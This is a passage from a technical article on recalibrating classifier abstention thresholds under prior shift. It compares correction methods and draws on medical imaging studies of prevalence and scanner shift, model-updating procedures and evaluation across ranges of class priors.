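| Capped scaling | Multiplies every probability by one factor, up to a maximum of 1 | 5.0% | 0.950 |
| Label shift | Adds the change in the prior's log-odds | 6.0% | 0.930 |
| Factorizable joint shift | Adds a constant chosen to give the right average | 5.0% | 0.932 |
| Logistic moment matching | Fits a slope and an intercept to match the target average and the old AUROC | 5.0% | 0.803 |

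After the textbook correction for prior shift, the probabilities average 6% instead of the target 5%. The correction assumes that the new scores are a mixture of the two old class distributions, which is false here. A developer who knows the new prior can run the same check by comparing it with the average corrected probability. If the two differ, either the margin is miscalibrated or the inputs have changed.

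The other four methods resemble logistic moment matching and have implied AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.802. Tasche recommends this group for credit risk because it gives suitably cautious estimates when a bank calculates its required capital. The example has no true labels, so it shows how much the methods disagree but not which is most accurate.

Moment matching is useful for an abstention threshold because it recovers a slope and an intercept without new labels. It assumes that the score ranks the new inputs as accurately as the old ones, which is guaranteed under a prior shift but not when the inputs change. Tasche also warns that the two equations may have no solution, or more than one.

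### Attributing a change in performance

If the new data is labeled, an engineer can test for each possible change separately. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) describes tests for a change in the inputs, the class shares, the inputs within each class, and the probability of each class given the input. The tests of the class shares and of the inputs within each class help identify prior shift.

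The probability of a class given the input is a poor guide to which explanation is right, because a prior shift changes it too, as it did for the humming clip. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups where performance fell sharply and tests whether the fall is explained by a change in particular input variables or in the outcome's probability given those variables. This can locate a problem, but it does not isolate prior shift, which usually changes both the inputs and that probability. Without labels, such attributions need strong assumptions. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes one earlier method as valid only if the distribution of the unshifted features, given the label and the shifted features, stays the same.

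Expected cost is simpler to decompose. Ferrer points out that error rates measured on one dataset can be weighted by the class shares expected in another. Suppose the recogniser from the first example, with its missed-abstention rate of 15% and false-abstention rate of 5%, moves from a site with 20% empty clips to one with 5%, and the rates rise to 30% and 8%. The normalized cost in the table is the expected cost divided by that of the best policy that ignores the input, so a value above 1 means that the system does worse than that policy.

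| | Expected cost | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| Old error rates, old prior | 0.070 | 0.35 |
| Old error rates, new prior | 0.055 | 1.10 |
| New error rates, new prior | 0.091 | 1.82 |

The prior shift lowers the cost by 0.015, and the change within the classes raises it by 0.036. But judged by the normalized cost, the prior shift alone would have made the old threshold worse than never abstaining. The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the error rates within the classes change first, they raise the cost by 0.054 and the prior shift lowers it by 0.033, so any report of such a decomposition should state the order.

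### Medical classifiers at new sites

Researchers have measured both kinds of shift in medical imaging systems. These systems detect disease instead of abstaining, but they also compare a score with a threshold, so the same mathematics applies with "has disease" in place of "calls for abstention".

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, isolated the effect of the prior. They trained networks for 30 medical tasks, then subsampled the test images until the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. With two classes, the largest shift changes the log-odds by 2.30. Calibration worsened as the shift grew, and temperature scaling was not enough to correct it. Bias-corrected temperature scaling worked, with each calibration example weighted by its class's new share divided by its old share.

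On the 24 two-class tasks, this repair lowered the expected cost by an average of 25% compared with using the raw scores. It needed only an estimate of the new prevalence, and slightly wrong estimates did little harm. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer. Few researchers seem to make such corrections. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on a challenge to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, still describes prevalence shift as a problem that common workflows do not adequately address.

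A change of scanner produces a different pattern. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer and chose the threshold on images from scanner A, of which 2.5% showed cancer. They then applied it to images from three other makes of scanner. The table gives Youden's index, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates.

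| Scanner | Images with cancer | Youden's index, old threshold | Youden's index after aligning the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

AUROC held up on all three scanners, but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed substantially. Prior shift cannot explain this change because it leaves both error rates the same. The distribution of scores within the classes must have shifted, most of all on scanner B. On scanners C and D, the index hardly changed because one error rate rose while the other fell by a similar amount.

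The researchers corrected the scores without labels by mapping each score from a new scanner to the score with the same rank on scanner A. About 250 cases were enough. The mapping assumes that the AUROC has not fallen and that the prevalence is roughly the same, which is reasonable for screening programmes with similar populations. The researchers advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear.

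Deployed systems have had similar problems. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK programme in which the vendor's threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. A change in prevalence alone could explain that increase only if about 30% of the women had cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites also required a new threshold because of a shift in the data.

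The threshold can also fail because the classifier has changed. *Beyond overall accuracy* describes an update to Lunit, a program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. After the update, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61, and keeping the old threshold cut the share of healthy people the program correctly cleared from 45.8% to 23.1%.

The ROC curve can change even when the AUROC stays similar. Netzer, Eith and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, tested one system on three sets of prostate scans and found AUROCs of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.82, which did not differ significantly. When the system caught 90% of clinically significant cancers, it correctly cleared 50%, 71% and 49% of the other patients, and the 71% was significantly higher than the other two figures. The three sets had nearly equal shares of cancers by design, so differences in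 prevalence do not explain why the system needed a different threshold at each institution.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The prior changed and the margin is calibrated | Add a constant | An estimate of the new prior, but no new labels |
| The margin has a scale error or an offset | Refit the slope and intercept | Labelled data, which can be old if the inputs within each class have not changed |
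| The inputs changed but the score is still useful | Label new data and choose the threshold from a cost curve | Enough labels from both classes, and more after each further change |
| No threshold does better than ignoring the input | Replace the score | New features or a new model, followed by a new calibration |

After refitting the regression on old labels, the engineer still has to add the change in prior log-odds. Alternatively, the engineer can plot a cost curve, which shows the expected cost at every threshold, and pick the lowest point. The cost curve doesn't require log-odds to be linear in the margin. But with few labels its lowest point can be due to chance, so the regression is safer when it appears to fit well.

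Medical statisticians have a formal procedure for deciding how much of a model to update. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* uses a series of likelihood-ratio tests to choose between the original model and three updates: a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and a complete refit. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applies the same approach to two models that predict early death after a heart-valve procedure. A complete refit is chosen only if there is enough evidence that the coefficients have changed.

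*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that when a model was updated regularly, simple recalibration always did at least as well as the more extensive updates (refitting and this testing procedure), both of which often needed substantially more data. All the updates did better than not updating the model.

Recalibration cannot repair a poor ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the gap between a real abstaining classifier and an ideal one into five parts, including errors from ranking and from a shift in the data. It shows that recalibration does little to close this gap if it preserves the order of the scores. Improving the ranking requires a score that uses more information, such as the network's internal features or the outputs of several models. *Selective Classification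 Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes two such scores, based on margins, and reports that they are more reliable than existing scores under shift. Its "label-shifted" inputs come from outside the known classes, so its results do not measure performance under prior shift.

### Why a fixed abstention rate does not fix the error rate

One shortcut is to fix the abstention rate instead of the threshold. To abstain on 20% of inputs, the system sorts the new margins and abstains on the highest fifth. This needs no labels, works for margins on any scale, and still works if every margin rises by the same amount.

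Keeping the abstention rate fixed fails when the prior π changes. If a system keeps abstaining on 50% of inputs after π has fallen from 50% to 5%, at least 45% of all inputs will be false abstentions, however good the score is. If π rises from 5% to 50% and the system still abstains on 5%, at least 45% of all inputs will be missed abstentions. The score alignment that Roschewitz and colleagues used for mammograms also needs a stable prevalence, because it gives every threshold the same rate of positive decisions as on the old data.

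Rabanser and Papernot give an upper limit on the accuracy of the answers a system gives when it abstains on its less confident ones. If the system has an overall accuracy A and answers a share C of inputs, even a perfect confidence ranking cannot raise the accuracy of its answers above A/C, or above 100% if C is smaller than A. For example, a system that answers 75% of questions could in principle answer all of those correctly if its overall accuracy is 80%. If its overall accuracy falls to 60%, at least 20% of its answers will be wrong.

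### Evaluation over a range of priors and costs

A test at one prior and one threshold can hide a scale error until the system is used on new data. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose evaluating medical classifiers over a range of class balances. They object that accuracy covers only one operating point and that AUROC assumes perfect calibration.

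The method reweights the labelled data to a possible new prior, corrects the classifier's probabilities for that prior, applies the threshold that follows from the costs, and measures the loss. It then averages the loss over a chosen range of priors. This builds on a theorem by Schervish, which states that any proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses from individual cost-based decisions. A proper scoring rule is a loss, such as cross-entropy, that is lowest on average when the classifier reports the true probabilities. The proposed score is a version of cross-entropy restricted to the priors that could plausibly occur.

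The normal example shows what this adds. The table gives the error rates after the textbook correction, with equal costs.

| Prior | Calibrated margin | Margin with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 12.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Average | 10.4% | 11.3% |

The two margins have the same AUROC and the same error rate at 50%, but their averages over the three priors differ.

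The range can be narrow. Flores and colleagues note that, when the prior is uncertain, a classifier needs calibrated probabilities only in the band where the threshold could fall. Ferrer shows that, with two classes, the normalized cost depends on the priors and error costs only through the ratio mπ/(f(1 − π)), where m and f are the costs of a missed and a false abstention. A developer can therefore express uncertainty about both priors and costs as a single range for this ratio.

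Reweighting old data changes only how much each class counts. It can show how a classifier would perform if cancer were half as common, but reweighting images from scanner A would not have revealed the problem with scanner B, whatever priors were used.
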